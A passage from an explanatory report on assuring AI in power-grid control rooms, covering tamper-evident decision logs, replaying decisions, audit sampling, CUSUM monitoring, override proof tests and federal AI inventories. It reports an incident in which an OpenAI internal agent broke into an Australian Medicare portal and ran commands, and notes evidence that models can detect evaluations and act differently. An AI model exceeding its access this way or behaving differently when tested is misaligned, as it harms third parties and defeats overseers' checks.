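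After a wrong disconnection, some people will have a reason to alter the record. Passwords keep out most of them, but usually not the administrator who runs the database. With tamper-evident logging, an administrator can still make changes, but other people can detect them. For the feeder 27 decision, which is record 418 in this example, it would work as follows:

1. The software joins record 418 to the hash of record 417 and computes a new hash from the two: *h*₄₁₈ = hash(*h*₄₁₇ + record 418), where + means joining the texts.
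2. A logging service signs the new hash with a private key that the AI and the engineers cannot use.
3. The software uses *h*₄₁₈ to compute the hash of record 419, and so on, so each hash depends on every earlier record.
4. Once an hour, the operator sends the latest hash, called a digest, to an outside party such as its regulator. The digest is only a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing useful about the network.
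5. An auditor later recomputes the hashes and compares them with the digests that the outside party kept.

If an administrator changes the age of the diagram from 31 hours to 13, the hash of record 418 changes and no longer matches the signed one. An administrator who had stolen the signing key could recalculate that hash and every later one, but could not change the digest that the regulator received at 03:00. They could still rewrite anything recorded since the last digest, so the operator might send digests every five minutes during a storm.

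Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes a prototype that also groups records into signed batches. The software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, until one hash is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor confirm that one record belongs to a batch of 2,000 using 11 other hashes, without seeing the other records. The prototype also issues a signed receipt for each record. Anyone who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record.

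| What happened | Would the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody altered or deleted a record covered by an outside digest | Yes |
| Somebody with the signing key rewrote records made since the last digest | No |
| The operator kept two versions of the log and gave a different one to each auditor | Only if the auditors compare digests |
| A faulty sensor or a mistaken engineer put false information in the record | No |
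| Somebody opened a breaker by a route that bypasses the log | No |

The operator needs evidence from outside the log to detect false entries and missing events. A crew's report can show that a location in the log is false. The operator can find missing records by comparing its log with the substations' own counts of breaker openings.

### Horizon and records that were false from the start

Britain's Post Office scandal shows the danger of treating a stored record as a true one. Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied for post office branches, was not AI. It sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible. The British government's page on the *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* attributes wrongful suspensions, terminations and prosecutions over more than two decades to the system's failures. About 1,000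 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. Subpostmasters had little chance of finding such evidence in software they did not own. The first volume of the inquiry's report, from July 2025, found that several senior people at the Post Office knew the earlier version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted, according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

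The High Court also found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into branch accounts remotely. Signatures identifying who made each entry might have exposed those insertions. But a hash chain would have preserved any false shortfall the software itself had calculated, and a prosecutor could then have told the court that the record was provably unaltered.

Establishing what happened in the Post Office Horizon case has taken a very long time. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report* lists 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses and over 270,000 documents. A year after the first volume, the inquiry's chair was still giving updates on the rest of the report (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

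The example operator should keep a fault register alongside its decision records that lists every known error in the AI, the sensors and the logging software, with the versions and dates affected. Anyone the operator accuses on the basis of a record should also get the register. If managers claim that the engineer ignored a warning about the old diagram, she should be able to check whether the software version in use at the time displayed one.

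### When a record counts as saved

The gateway at the example operator stores the record before it sends a command. Beshane distinguishes two modes of storage. In buffered mode, the software places the record in the computer's temporary memory and carries on, so a power cut a moment later can erase it. In synchronised mode, the software waits until the storage device confirms that it has written the record. The prototype's receipt shows whether the record has been synchronised.

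In the main test, with four requests in progress at once, a buffered record took a median of 0.14 milliseconds and a synchronised one took 16 milliseconds. The prototype could handle about 27,000 buffered records a second, but about 240 synchronised ones. Beshane ran the tests on a single Apple computer, with a simple rule in place of an AI and no network delays. Beshane also acknowledges that an earlier version of the project claimed performance that its released software did not reproduce, so the new figures are best treated as rough until someone else repeats the tests.

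If each of the example operator's 2,000 records a year took 16 milliseconds, the total delay would be 32 seconds a year, so even a large error in these timings would not matter here. A service that makes thousands of decisions a second may need the buffered mode, but a control room has no good reason to choose it.

Waiting until a record is saved to one local disk protects it from a power cut, but not from a flood in the server room, so the operator also needs a copy at another site. Because a storm may have cut the link to that site, the gateway should send the command once the local copy is safe, and send the second copy as soon as it can.

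The record also needs two entries, one before the command and one after the breaker responds. If the computer crashes in between, staff will find the first entry without the second and know they must check the breaker. On restart, Beshane's prototype discards an incomplete final entry but will not open a log with a gap in its numbering. Checking and reading back 100,000 records took about one second.

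### Whether to act when the log is down

Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests if it cannot save a record. This is the right response for the AI, because an intruder who wanted to open breakers unnoticed would probably disable the log first. As with a failed token check, the refusal should apply only to the AI, and engineers should still be able to switch by hand.

Those engineers still have to record what they do. They could use a recorded phone line or paper forms numbered in advance, so that a missing form would be noticed. Somebody then enters the decisions in the main log within 24 hours, marks the entries as late and keeps the originals. Manual work is slower, so a log failure during a severe storm may require the same extra engineers as a failure of the AI.

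A second log on separate hardware would make such failures rarer, and the AI could continue as long as one log was working. If both logs fail, the simple backup controller should take over from the battery-charging AI.

### Who holds the evidence

If an operator rents its AI, the supplier may hold most of the evidence, and the operator may lose access to it when the contract ends. The example operator should keep the original decision records in its own store, in a documented format that other software can read, together with the public keys needed to check the signatures.

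Some evidence, including the model itself, will stay with the supplier. The contract should require the supplier to hand over its logs and to keep each retired version of the model working for as long as the operator keeps the records. It should also cover the supplier's sale or bankruptcy, perhaps by having a third party hold a copy of each version. Once a year, the operator could try to reconstruct a decision from two winters earlier without the supplier's help.

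An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how much can depend on another organisation's records. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister later released to parliament, to reconstruct what followed.

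| Time in eastern Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent retrieved public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the incident after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the email in a daily sweep |
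| 14 September | They began to check whether the weakness was real |
| 15 September | They confirmed it |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident |

The government did not know about the access for 83 days, and OpenAI knew for at least the last 29 of them. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and the prime minister said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Until OpenAI wrote to it, the government had no reason to look for evidence, and the relevant server logs could have expired in the meantime.

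OpenAI said in its email that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server, and had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the company offered to supply supporting evidence. To check that conclusion independently, Services Australia would need its own logs of what the server sent out, preferably kept on a separate machine because the agent had been able to write to the server. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that a forensic investigation was under way with help from Australia's signals intelligence agency.

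The email then stayed in the inbox for about 35 hours. For the example operator, the lesson is to give suppliers a phone number that somebody answers at night, and to state in the contract how soon they must call it. The statutory reporting deadlines mostly start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to find this one.

### Clocks

Accounts differ on the date of the Medicare incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister dated the access to 18 June. The released papers put it early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time, which may explain the difference. An operator should store every time in UTC and convert it only for display, because local times can repeat. In Britain,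 01:30 occurs twice on the last Sunday in October, when the clocks go back.

The clocks also have to agree. If the gateway's clock and a substation's clock can each be wrong by 3 seconds, their logs can disagree by 6. If the logs showed an engineer pressing "stop" 5 seconds before a breaker opened, an investigator could not tell which happened first. All devices should take their time from a common source and record how far they had drifted at each correction. Beshane's prototype numbers its records, which fixes their order within one log, but it doesn't verify the times it receives.

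### Secrecy and personal data

A complete record of the feeder 27 decision would include the caller's voice, the engineer's name and the homes with medical equipment. It would also list the sensors that had failed, which an attacker could use. The operator therefore can't publish its records in full, but it could give the regulator full access and the public a shorter version.

Health details can go in a separate encrypted store, with only a hash of them in the decision record. When the operator no longer has a lawful reason to keep the details, it deletes them, and the chain of hashes stays intact. Beshane's prototype also stores hashes instead of the original requests, but the paper cautions that hashing does not hide a guessable value. If 3,000 homes are on a feeder, anyone with a list of their addresses could hash each one and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each address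 before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

An investigation needs the inputs as well as their hashes, because a hash can prove that a copy of the inputs is genuine, but nobody can recover the inputs from it. The operator therefore has to keep the network data for as long as it may need to explain the decision, even if it deletes the health details earlier.

Staff also have a legitimate interest in privacy. If managers search the recordings for reasons to discipline people, engineers may move difficult conversations to private phones, and investigators would then face the same disputed recollections as at Manchester.

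### Replaying a decision

Suppose the investigator suspects that the old diagram caused the mistake on feeder 27. If the AI is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, the investigator can test this easily. They run version 4.2 on the saved inputs, confirm that it again picks feeder 27, then substitute a correct diagram and run it again. If it now picks feeder 31, the old diagram caused the mistake. The test requires a saved copy of the inputs exactly as the AI received them, because staff may have corrected the main database since.

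Language models are harder to replay because their answers vary. The example operator might use one only to draft the explanation that the engineer reads beside the recommendation. Running it again may produce different text, and the supplier may have retired the model. The stored text is then the only good evidence of what she read. The record should also contain the full prompt, the documents the model retrieved, its settings and its version.

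Repeated runs can still show whether a fault recurs. Suppose the explanation for feeder 27 failed to mention the low voltage on feeder 31, and the investigator finds the same omission in 17 of 100 new runs (invented figures). The fault is then a recurring one and will mislead other engineers. If the omission appeared in none of the 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to testing, so failing to reproduce an answer is weak evidence that the record is false.

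An agent may also have queried databases that have since changed, so the investigator has to supply the replies it received on the night. The investigator must also make sure that the replayed agent has no connection to a real breaker.

The stored explanation is evidence of what the engineer read, but not of why the AI chose feeder 27. At the example operator, a separate language model would write the explanation without access to the calculation that ranked the feeders. When one language model both decides and explains, the explanation is still generated text. Developers train these models to produce text that people find helpful and plausible, and a plausible reason may have had no effect on the choice.

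An investigator can test a stated reason by changing the input it cites. If the AI's explanation for picking feeder 27 cites low voltage there, the investigator sets that reading to normal and runs the AI again. If the AI still picks feeder 27, the low reading was not necessary for its choice. If it picks another feeder, the reading mattered, though the rest of the explanation could still be wrong.

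People can also give reasons they thought of only after the decision, especially if they have talked to colleagues. This is partly why investigators usually trust notes made at the time more than later recollections, and why the engineer should state her reason before she knows what the crew found.

### Auditing a sample of records

An assessor can test a random sample of records instead of reading all 2,000. For each one, an engineer who was not on duty tries to answer the five questions from the record alone. If the answers are complete and agree with outside evidence, such as the crew's report, the decision counts as reconstructable.

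Suppose the assessor draws 59 records and all of them pass. If 5% of all records were defective, the probability of drawing 59 good ones would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are defective. With 58 records the probability would be 5.1%, just too high.

One failure among the 59 records would raise the upper bound to about 8%. The assessor should not then discard the sample and draw another until one passes. Allowing for one failure would have required a sample of 93 records from the start. The test is also fairly strict, because an operator with only 2% defective records would pass it 30% of the time.

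For the example operator, "fewer than 5%" offers limited reassurance, because 5% of 2,000 records is 100, the same as the number of disconnections in a year. A random sample of 59 would contain only about three disconnections, so all 59 could be reconstructable even if nearly every disconnection record were useless. The assessor should therefore test disconnection records separately. If a random 45 of the 100 were all reconstructable, that would support the same 95% claim about disconnections alone, but with so few records it makes more sense to check them all.

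The assessor should choose the sample, and the operator should learn which records are in it only after the decision log is closed, so that nobody can edit them before the assessment. A sample drawn from that log can't include a decision that nobody recorded, so for disconnections the assessor should start from the breakers' event logs and ask for the decision record that matches each time a breaker opened.

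## Setting how often to verify the system again

"Continuous verification" can mean three activities: software that checks every decision as it happens, re-evaluation on fixed dates, or a retest after something changes. A supplier that promises it may be offering only the software checks, so a buyer should ask about all three. Nobody has settled how often to re-evaluate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with specialists from government, industry and universities, where one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" and the right interval remained an open question.

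### What each kind of check can detect

| Kind of check | Example for the example operator | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every decision | The gateway refuses a command if the network diagram is more than 24 hours old | Missing or old data, forbidden commands, conditions outside the tested range | A plausible recommendation for the wrong feeder |
| On fixed dates | Engineers run 300 new simulated disconnections every three months | Slow decline, including decline from causes nobody noticed | A sudden fault that starts just after the test |
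| After an event | Engineers retest when the supplier changes the model | Harm from a change that staff know about | Changes that nobody reported |

The checks on every decision take little effort, and a check on the diagram's age would have blocked the mistaken disconnection of feeder 27. But these checks would not catch a bad decision the AI made with an up-to-date diagram. To find that kind of error, someone has to compare the AI's answers with the correct ones.

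### Events that should trigger a retest

- A new model version, even if the supplier describes the change as minor.
- Changed sensors or a changed network. A new line may move a street from one feeder to another, and a new voltage sensor may report more often than the old one did.
- A new season or hazard. An AI tested on windstorms may do badly in its first ice storm, when lines come down with hardly any wind.
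- An incident or a near miss, including one at another operator with the same software. A supplier's warning that its AI can give improper advice belongs here too.
- A new use, such as a move from advice only to action on approval, or a first winter on a neighbouring company's network.

Some changes happen too gradually to have a date. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on possible AI uses at nuclear sites, gives the example of ageing motors. The equipment slowly stops behaving as it did in the training data, even though nobody has replaced any of it. Only regular checks can find this kind of change.

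Supplier updates are probably the most frequent trigger. Participants in NIST's workshops complained of the effort of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors". An operator can't retest after an update it doesn't know about, and a supplier that runs the model on its own computers could change it without changing the version number. The example operator can check for this by running a fixed set of, say, 50 reference cases every morning. If the AI is deterministic, any changed answer means something in the system has changed. With a language model, the operator would have to look for a shift in how often each answer appears.

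When an update arrives, engineers can save time by running the old and new versions on the same cases and judging only those where they disagree. Suppose the versions disagree on 40 (an invented figure) of 3,000 simulated disconnections. At ten minutes each, judging those 40 takes under 7 hours, while judging all 3,000 would take 500. Where the versions agree, both may be wrong, but the new one is no worse. This comparison shows whether the update made the AI worse on the simulated cases, but the operator still needs the full test to show whether the AI is good enough.

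CISA recommends continuously refining AI models with new data from the equipment, to make them more precise and reduce false alarms. But every refinement creates a new version, and evidence about the old one then counts for less. An operator that retrained its AI every month would never collect more than about eight live disconnections on any version. *Trustworthy AI series, part three*, an article by the consultancy Smith Institute, treats retraining as a controlled change that requires replaying past scenarios, retesting unusual cases and updating the evidence. It offers no supporting data, but the advice follows from how few disconnections each version would collect. The example operator could accept new models once a year, in summer, and install urgent security fixes to the surrounding software at any time.

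### Watching the inputs and the outputs

Between retests, the operator can monitor the AI's input data for drift without waiting to find out whether its recommendations were right. For example, software can detect within days that new solar panels have changed the voltage readings on a feeder.

However, input monitoring can flag unusual inputs that are harmless and miss harmful changes that leave every input looking normal. If engineers reconnect part of the network, for example, an ordinary low-voltage reading on feeder 27 may point to a fault on a different line than before. Monitoring many inputs also produces many false alarms. If the operator watched 50 inputs, each with an independent 1% daily chance of a false alarm (invented figures), at least one would go off on about 40% of days, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

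The outputs are also available immediately. In CISA's fictional example of an AI that predicts equipment downtime, statistical process control flags predictions outside the usual range. The example operator could similarly count recommended disconnections per storm and investigate a sudden rise.

A better signal might be how often the AI disagrees with the simple ranking rule that the operator keeps as a fallback. The operator can run the two side by side and compare their choices. If they usually disagree on 10% of disconnections and this rises to 20% (invented figures), either the AI or the rule has become worse, or storms have changed, and engineers have to find out which. A participant in a NIST workshop asked how to detect when a model has become stale, and growing disagreement with a simpler rule is at least a warning that takes little effort to get.

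### Watching the outcomes

The most direct evidence of decline is a rise in errors. One or two extra errors may be bad luck, so the operator needs a rule for when to act. A standard choice is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score. The operator picks an acceptable error rate *p*₀ and a bad one *p*₁ that it wants to notice. After each outcome, software updates the score *S*:

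*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ)

where *x*ₙ = ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the recommendation was wrong, and *x*ₙ = ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it was right.

Each *x* measures, in log-likelihood units, how much better the bad rate explains that outcome than the acceptable rate does. With *p*₀ = 1% and *p*₁ = 3%, a wrong recommendation adds 1.10 to the score and a correct one subtracts about 0.02, so one error outweighs 50 correct recommendations. The score never drops below zero, so a long good run cannot hide a later decline.

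Suppose the alarm threshold is 4.6. Starting from zero, five errors within 48 outcomes would reach it. If the true error rate has risen to 3%, the score grows on average by

0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0132

per outcome, and 4.6 / 0.0132 ≈ 350 outcomes. This simple division slightly overstates the average delay, which a fuller calculation puts at about 300, but the delay varies so much from one run to the next that 350 is a sensible figure to plan with.

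The example operator's 2,000 (invented) recommendations a year would supply 350 outcomes in about 9 weeks. Its 100 disconnections a year would take about 3.5 years to supply the same number. A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms, as the table shows.

| Alarm threshold | Outcomes needed to notice a rise from 1% to 3% | Delay over all 2,000 recommendations | Delay over 100 disconnections | Average time between false alarms, over all recommendations |
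|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 230 | 6 weeks | 2.3 years | 15 months |
| 4.6 | 350 | 9 weeks | 3.5 years | 7 years |
| 6.9 | 520 | 14 weeks | 5.2 years | 70 years |

A threshold of 4.6 seems a fair compromise for all recommendations together, but no threshold works for disconnections alone. Even with a threshold of 3.0, the operator would wait more than two years for the alarm. With 4.6, the AI would have picked the wrong feeder about ten times before the alarm, when three or four mistakes would have been normal. The test can still detect a collapse in accuracy. If one disconnection in five were wrong, the alarm would go off after about 25 disconnections, or three months.

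Monitoring the error rate across all 2,000 recommendations would not reliably reveal a problem with disconnections. If the error rate for disconnections rose from 1% to 3% and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.1%, which the test would be unlikely to detect. Participants in NIST's workshops referred to the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are plentiful. An operator that monitored only the overall rate would have reliable early warning of problems with the order of visits to minor faults, but almost none of problems with the decisions that can kill.

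The delays in weeks are also accurate only if recommendations arrive evenly through the year. They come during storms, so an AI that deteriorates in April may show no sign of it until November.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The CUSUM test depends on knowing whether each recommendation was right. Rao and colleagues found that such information is often late, expensive or missing. If the example operator learned the outcome of only 60% of its recommendations (an invented share), the 9-week delay would become 15 weeks.

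Some outcomes stay unknown because staff followed the advice. Suppose the AI recommends disconnecting a feeder because a leaning tree is about to bring the line down. If an engineer disconnects it and a crew removes the tree, nobody can say whether the line would have fallen. If a crew visits fault A before fault B on the AI's advice, the operator never learns what the opposite order would have achieved. When the AI recommends nothing, usually nobody checks whether it missed a problem.

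Counting a recommendation as correct unless somebody complains can disable the test. If half of all errors never came to light, a real rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% would look like a rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. At an apparent rate of 1.5%, the score drifts slightly downwards, and the alarm would take over a year on average instead of nine weeks. Software should therefore leave unknown outcomes out of the score and report how many there are. If errors are harder to discover than correct answers, the score will still be biased, so the operator also has to look for some of the missing outcomes.

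For minor decisions, such as the order of visits, the dispatcher could decide without the AI in a random tenth of cases, much as the Swedish ambulance trial did, and the operator could compare the delays. Nobody should choose at random whether to disconnect a live line. For that decision, the operator could send crews after each storm to inspect a random sample of feeders that the AI left on, starting with those that lost some voltage. This takes crew time, but it is one of the few ways to find lines that the AI missed and no caller reported.

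### Checking decisions that are rare and grave

Because live outcomes arrive too slowly, the example operator needs simulated disconnections as well. Suppose it runs 300 new ones every three months and treats seven or more errors as a failure. An AI whose error rate is still 1% would fail about 3% of these tests by chance, or about one false alarm every eight years. An AI whose error rate had risen to 3% would fail about 80% of them. The operator would probably notice the decline within three to six months instead of 3.5 years. Each test would take about 50 hours of an engineer's time.

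Each test needs new cases that include what has changed on the network since the last test, because a simulator that still models last year's network will keep giving last year's result. Rao and colleagues also cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests. This concern applies mainly to language models and agents. An operator that uses them should make test inputs look exactly like live ones, including the usual gaps and spelling mistakes in field reports.

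Experts can learn from a single case what a statistical test would need many cases to establish. An expert who read the record of the feeder 27 mistake would see that the diagram was 31 hours old and could ask at once how often diagrams are that old. A single wrong disconnection should therefore be enough to trigger a review. Reviewers should also read some disconnections that turned out well, because an AI can pick the right feeder by luck when its data is bad. Like engineers on shift, reviewers should choose a feeder before they see the AI's answer.

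### What nuclear regulators have done

Nuclear operators have a similar problem because serious events are too rare for them to wait and learn from. In a project that ended in March 2026, ONR worked with other British regulators and four nuclear companies on two possible uses of AI, interpreting X-ray images of welds and sorting radioactive waste. The participants wrote mock assurance cases with three main claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them initially, and that "the system meets the requirements in the future".

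The claim about the future is useful to copy because, without it, an assurance case can stay formally complete while its evidence goes out of date. ONR says operators may need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until they understand the risks better. For the example operator, this would mean testing more often in the first winter and lengthening the intervals only if the results are good. ONR also refers to an earlier trial in which regulators recommended monitoring for drift, so that the AI does not inadvertently defeat safety measures.

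However, both uses involved AI that does a single task and stops learning once training ends, which makes it easier to verify than a model that changes in service. ONR found no fundamental reason the two concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. But the report is not a formal regulatory position, and there are still few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear sites.

OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* covers a use closer to a control room, AI that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear plant. The project's participants concluded that being able to explain the AI's output is not enough where safety is at stake, and that several independent layers of protection remain essential. They recommended that working groups draft good practice, including standards for verifying AI. Operators therefore do not yet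 have an agreed nuclear standard for verification that they can adopt.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants did suggest some practical measures, including independent verification of the data, tight boundaries that keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on, and a rule-based or physical model to corroborate its output. The example operator's comparison with a simple rule is a modest version of this last measure. The group also saw a benefit in giving regulators live access to plant data, but worried that this might shift legal responsibility. The worry is reasonable, because an operator could later argue that the regulator had seen the same warning and done nothing.

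Most other nuclear work on AI is more general. NRC, the American regulator, reviewed its regulations and over 500 guides in 2024 and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. That year, it also published shared principles with its British and Canadian counterparts (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024), which the three regulators described as neither requirements nor guidance. MeriTalk, a trade outlet, reports that the principles call for continuous monitoring and quotes a remark that AI's rapid pace is "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow, methodical approach to change. An electricity distributor faces the same conflict whenever its supplier updates the model faster than engineers can test it, and slowing the updates is usually safer than shortening the tests.

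### Proof tests for the override

The override needs its own tests, because a fault can stay hidden until somebody needs to use the override. For example, a software update might change a permission so that the "suspend" button no longer works at one substation, and the screen would look normal for months. Engineers who maintain emergency shutdown equipment check for such faults with proof tests, in which they periodically operate a rarely used protective function.

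They measure the result as the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the function does not work at a random moment when someone needs it. If hidden faults appear at a rate *λ* per year and the tests are *T* years apart, the formula is approximately

average probability of failure on demand ≈ *λT*/2

A fault appears during one interval with a probability of about *λT*. It is equally likely to appear at any time in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

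If an override develops 0.1 hidden faults a year (an invented rate, equal to one every ten years), yearly tests leave a 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5% chance that it fails when needed. With monthly tests, the chance is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4%. An operator that moved from yearly to monthly tests would cut the chance of failure by a factor of 12 without buying new equipment.

The formula assumes that faults appear at a constant rate, that *λT* is small, that each test finds every fault, and that staff repair faults immediately. The assumption about finding every fault is the most doubtful. A monthly test might confirm that the gateway rejects the AI's commands but not operate a real breaker, because doing so would cut off a district. Suppose the monthly test finds 80% of faults and the other 20% stay hidden until a complete test, done every five years. Those hidden faults alone contribute 0.02 ×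 5 / 2 = 5%, so the override would be no more reliable than with one complete test a year. The example operator should therefore run a test that operates a real breaker at least once a year, perhaps while the feeder is already off for maintenance.

Tests also carry risks. A mistake during a test could open a live breaker, and the override may be unavailable while engineers work on it. The table adds this downtime to the downtime from hidden faults, assuming each test disables the override for one hour (another invented figure).

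| Interval between tests | Unavailable through hidden faults | Unavailable during tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0% | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 3 months | 1.25% | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| 1 month | 0.42% | 0.14% | 0.55% |
| 1 week | 0.10% | 0.59% | 0.69% |
| 1 day | 0.01% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The best interval is between one week and one month, and daily tests would be almost as bad as yearly ones. Testing on calm days makes the downtime less harmful, since the operator mostly needs the override in storms, but it doesn't help if an engineer forgets to reconnect something afterwards. If this happened in one test out of 200 and nobody noticed until the next test, it would add 0.5 percentage points to every row. A second person should therefore check that the override works again before the engineer leaves.

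The numbers cover only the equipment, so the operator still needs the exercises that test its engineers.

### A schedule for the example operator

The operator and the schedule below are both invented. The schedule gives every check an owner and states what happens if the check is missed or failed. In a real schedule, each owner should be a named person.

| Check | Interval | Also triggered by | Owner | If missed | If failed |
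|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data, working sensors, permitted limits | Every recommendation | None needed | Control systems engineer | The gateway blocks the command | The gateway blocks the command |
| 50 reference cases | Every morning | Notice of any update | Control systems engineer | Advice only after 48 hours | Advice only until staff know what changed |
| CUSUM score over all recommendations | Weekly | An unusual storm | Assurance engineer from outside the AI project | Advice only after two missed weeks | Investigation at 3.0; affected function paused at 4.6 |
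| Comparison of each disconnection with the crew's report | Within five working days | Every wrong or missed disconnection | Engineer who was not on duty | Disconnections return to advice only | Disconnections paused until a review finds the cause |
| 300 new simulated disconnections | Every three months, including one test just before the storm season | New version, changed sensors or network, new hazard, new use | Assurance engineer | Disconnections return to advice only after 14 days | AI stops recommending disconnections |
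| Override test as far as the gateway | Monthly, on a calm day | Any change to the gateway or a substation link | Shift manager | Advice only after one week | AI loses its route to the equipment until a repair and a retest |
| Override test through to a breaker | Yearly | New breaker controls | Shift manager | Same as a missed monthly test | Same as a failed monthly test |
| Review of the whole assurance case | Every summer | Serious incident or new use | Head of network operations | No authority for the next storm season | Authority only for the functions that passed |

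A failed simulation test has a stricter consequence than a missed one. If the operator knows that the AI picks the wrong feeder too often, showing its advice would mislead some engineers even if they did the switching themselves. If the test is only late, the advice is probably as good as it was last month, but an engineer should do the switching.

The operator can enforce the deadlines through the AI's authority token. Each hour, before renewing the token, the signing service checks whether any test is overdue. If one is, the service issues a token with narrower powers, so no manager has to decide to restrict a popular system because of a late test. But a deadline could fall during a storm, when a sudden change in how the AI works would itself be dangerous. The service should therefore warn the owner two weeks ahead. If a test is late but not failed, the on-call manager may extend the deadline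 once, by 24 hours, with a recorded reason.

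## Measuring and closing the gap between deployment and assurance

Many operators started using AI before they had the tests, tokens and records that would justify relying on it. An assurance gap is the time, or the share of decisions, for which a system is used without current evidence that it is fit for that use. Nobody appears to have measured the gap across critical infrastructure. The closest figures come from the US federal government, which requires its agencies to list their AI.

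### What the federal figures show

According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

This figure measures the assurance gap only indirectly. An agency may have tested a system and left the form blank, or filled in the form after a poor test. The figure also counts uses rather than decisions, so a tool that makes ten decisions a year counts the same as one that makes a million. It is also out of date because agencies began publishing these inventories in January 2026, before OMB's 3 April deadline for completing its risk practices.

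FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what agencies had done by shortly after the deadline.

| Agency | What it reported or changed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said its active uses complied; listed one as high-impact | Nothing reported |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Nothing reported |
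| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring plans unfinished, independent review not completed |
| State | Retired one high-impact use | No information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact | One deployed high-impact use did not meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact | No reply to questions |
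| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory | No reply to questions |

Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to GovExec (2026), so its update alone has probably lowered the 85% figure considerably. Homeland Security and Transportation, two of the departments closest to infrastructure, had published nothing new.

An agency can remove a system from the non-compliant list by bringing it into compliance, switching it off or reclassifying it, but only the first two make anyone safer. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, objects that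 the principal basis is hard to judge when an AI informs a person who then decides. An agency that used the example operator's software only for advice could argue that the engineer's judgment was the principal basis, even if she had ten minutes to decide and followed the AI nearly every time.

Agencies also apply the "high impact" label at very different rates. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the health department gave it to two of its nearly 450 AI uses, while Veterans Affairs gave it to 59% of its own. Both departments deal with people's health, so differences in their work probably don't explain the whole gap.

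Waivers have been rare. In the one that FedScoop describes, the Department of Energy waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. The low number is not very reassuring, because an agency that relabels a system as not high-impact no longer needs a waiver.

Agencies' records were already poor in fiscal year 2022. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it checked for that year.

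### Infrastructure has no count

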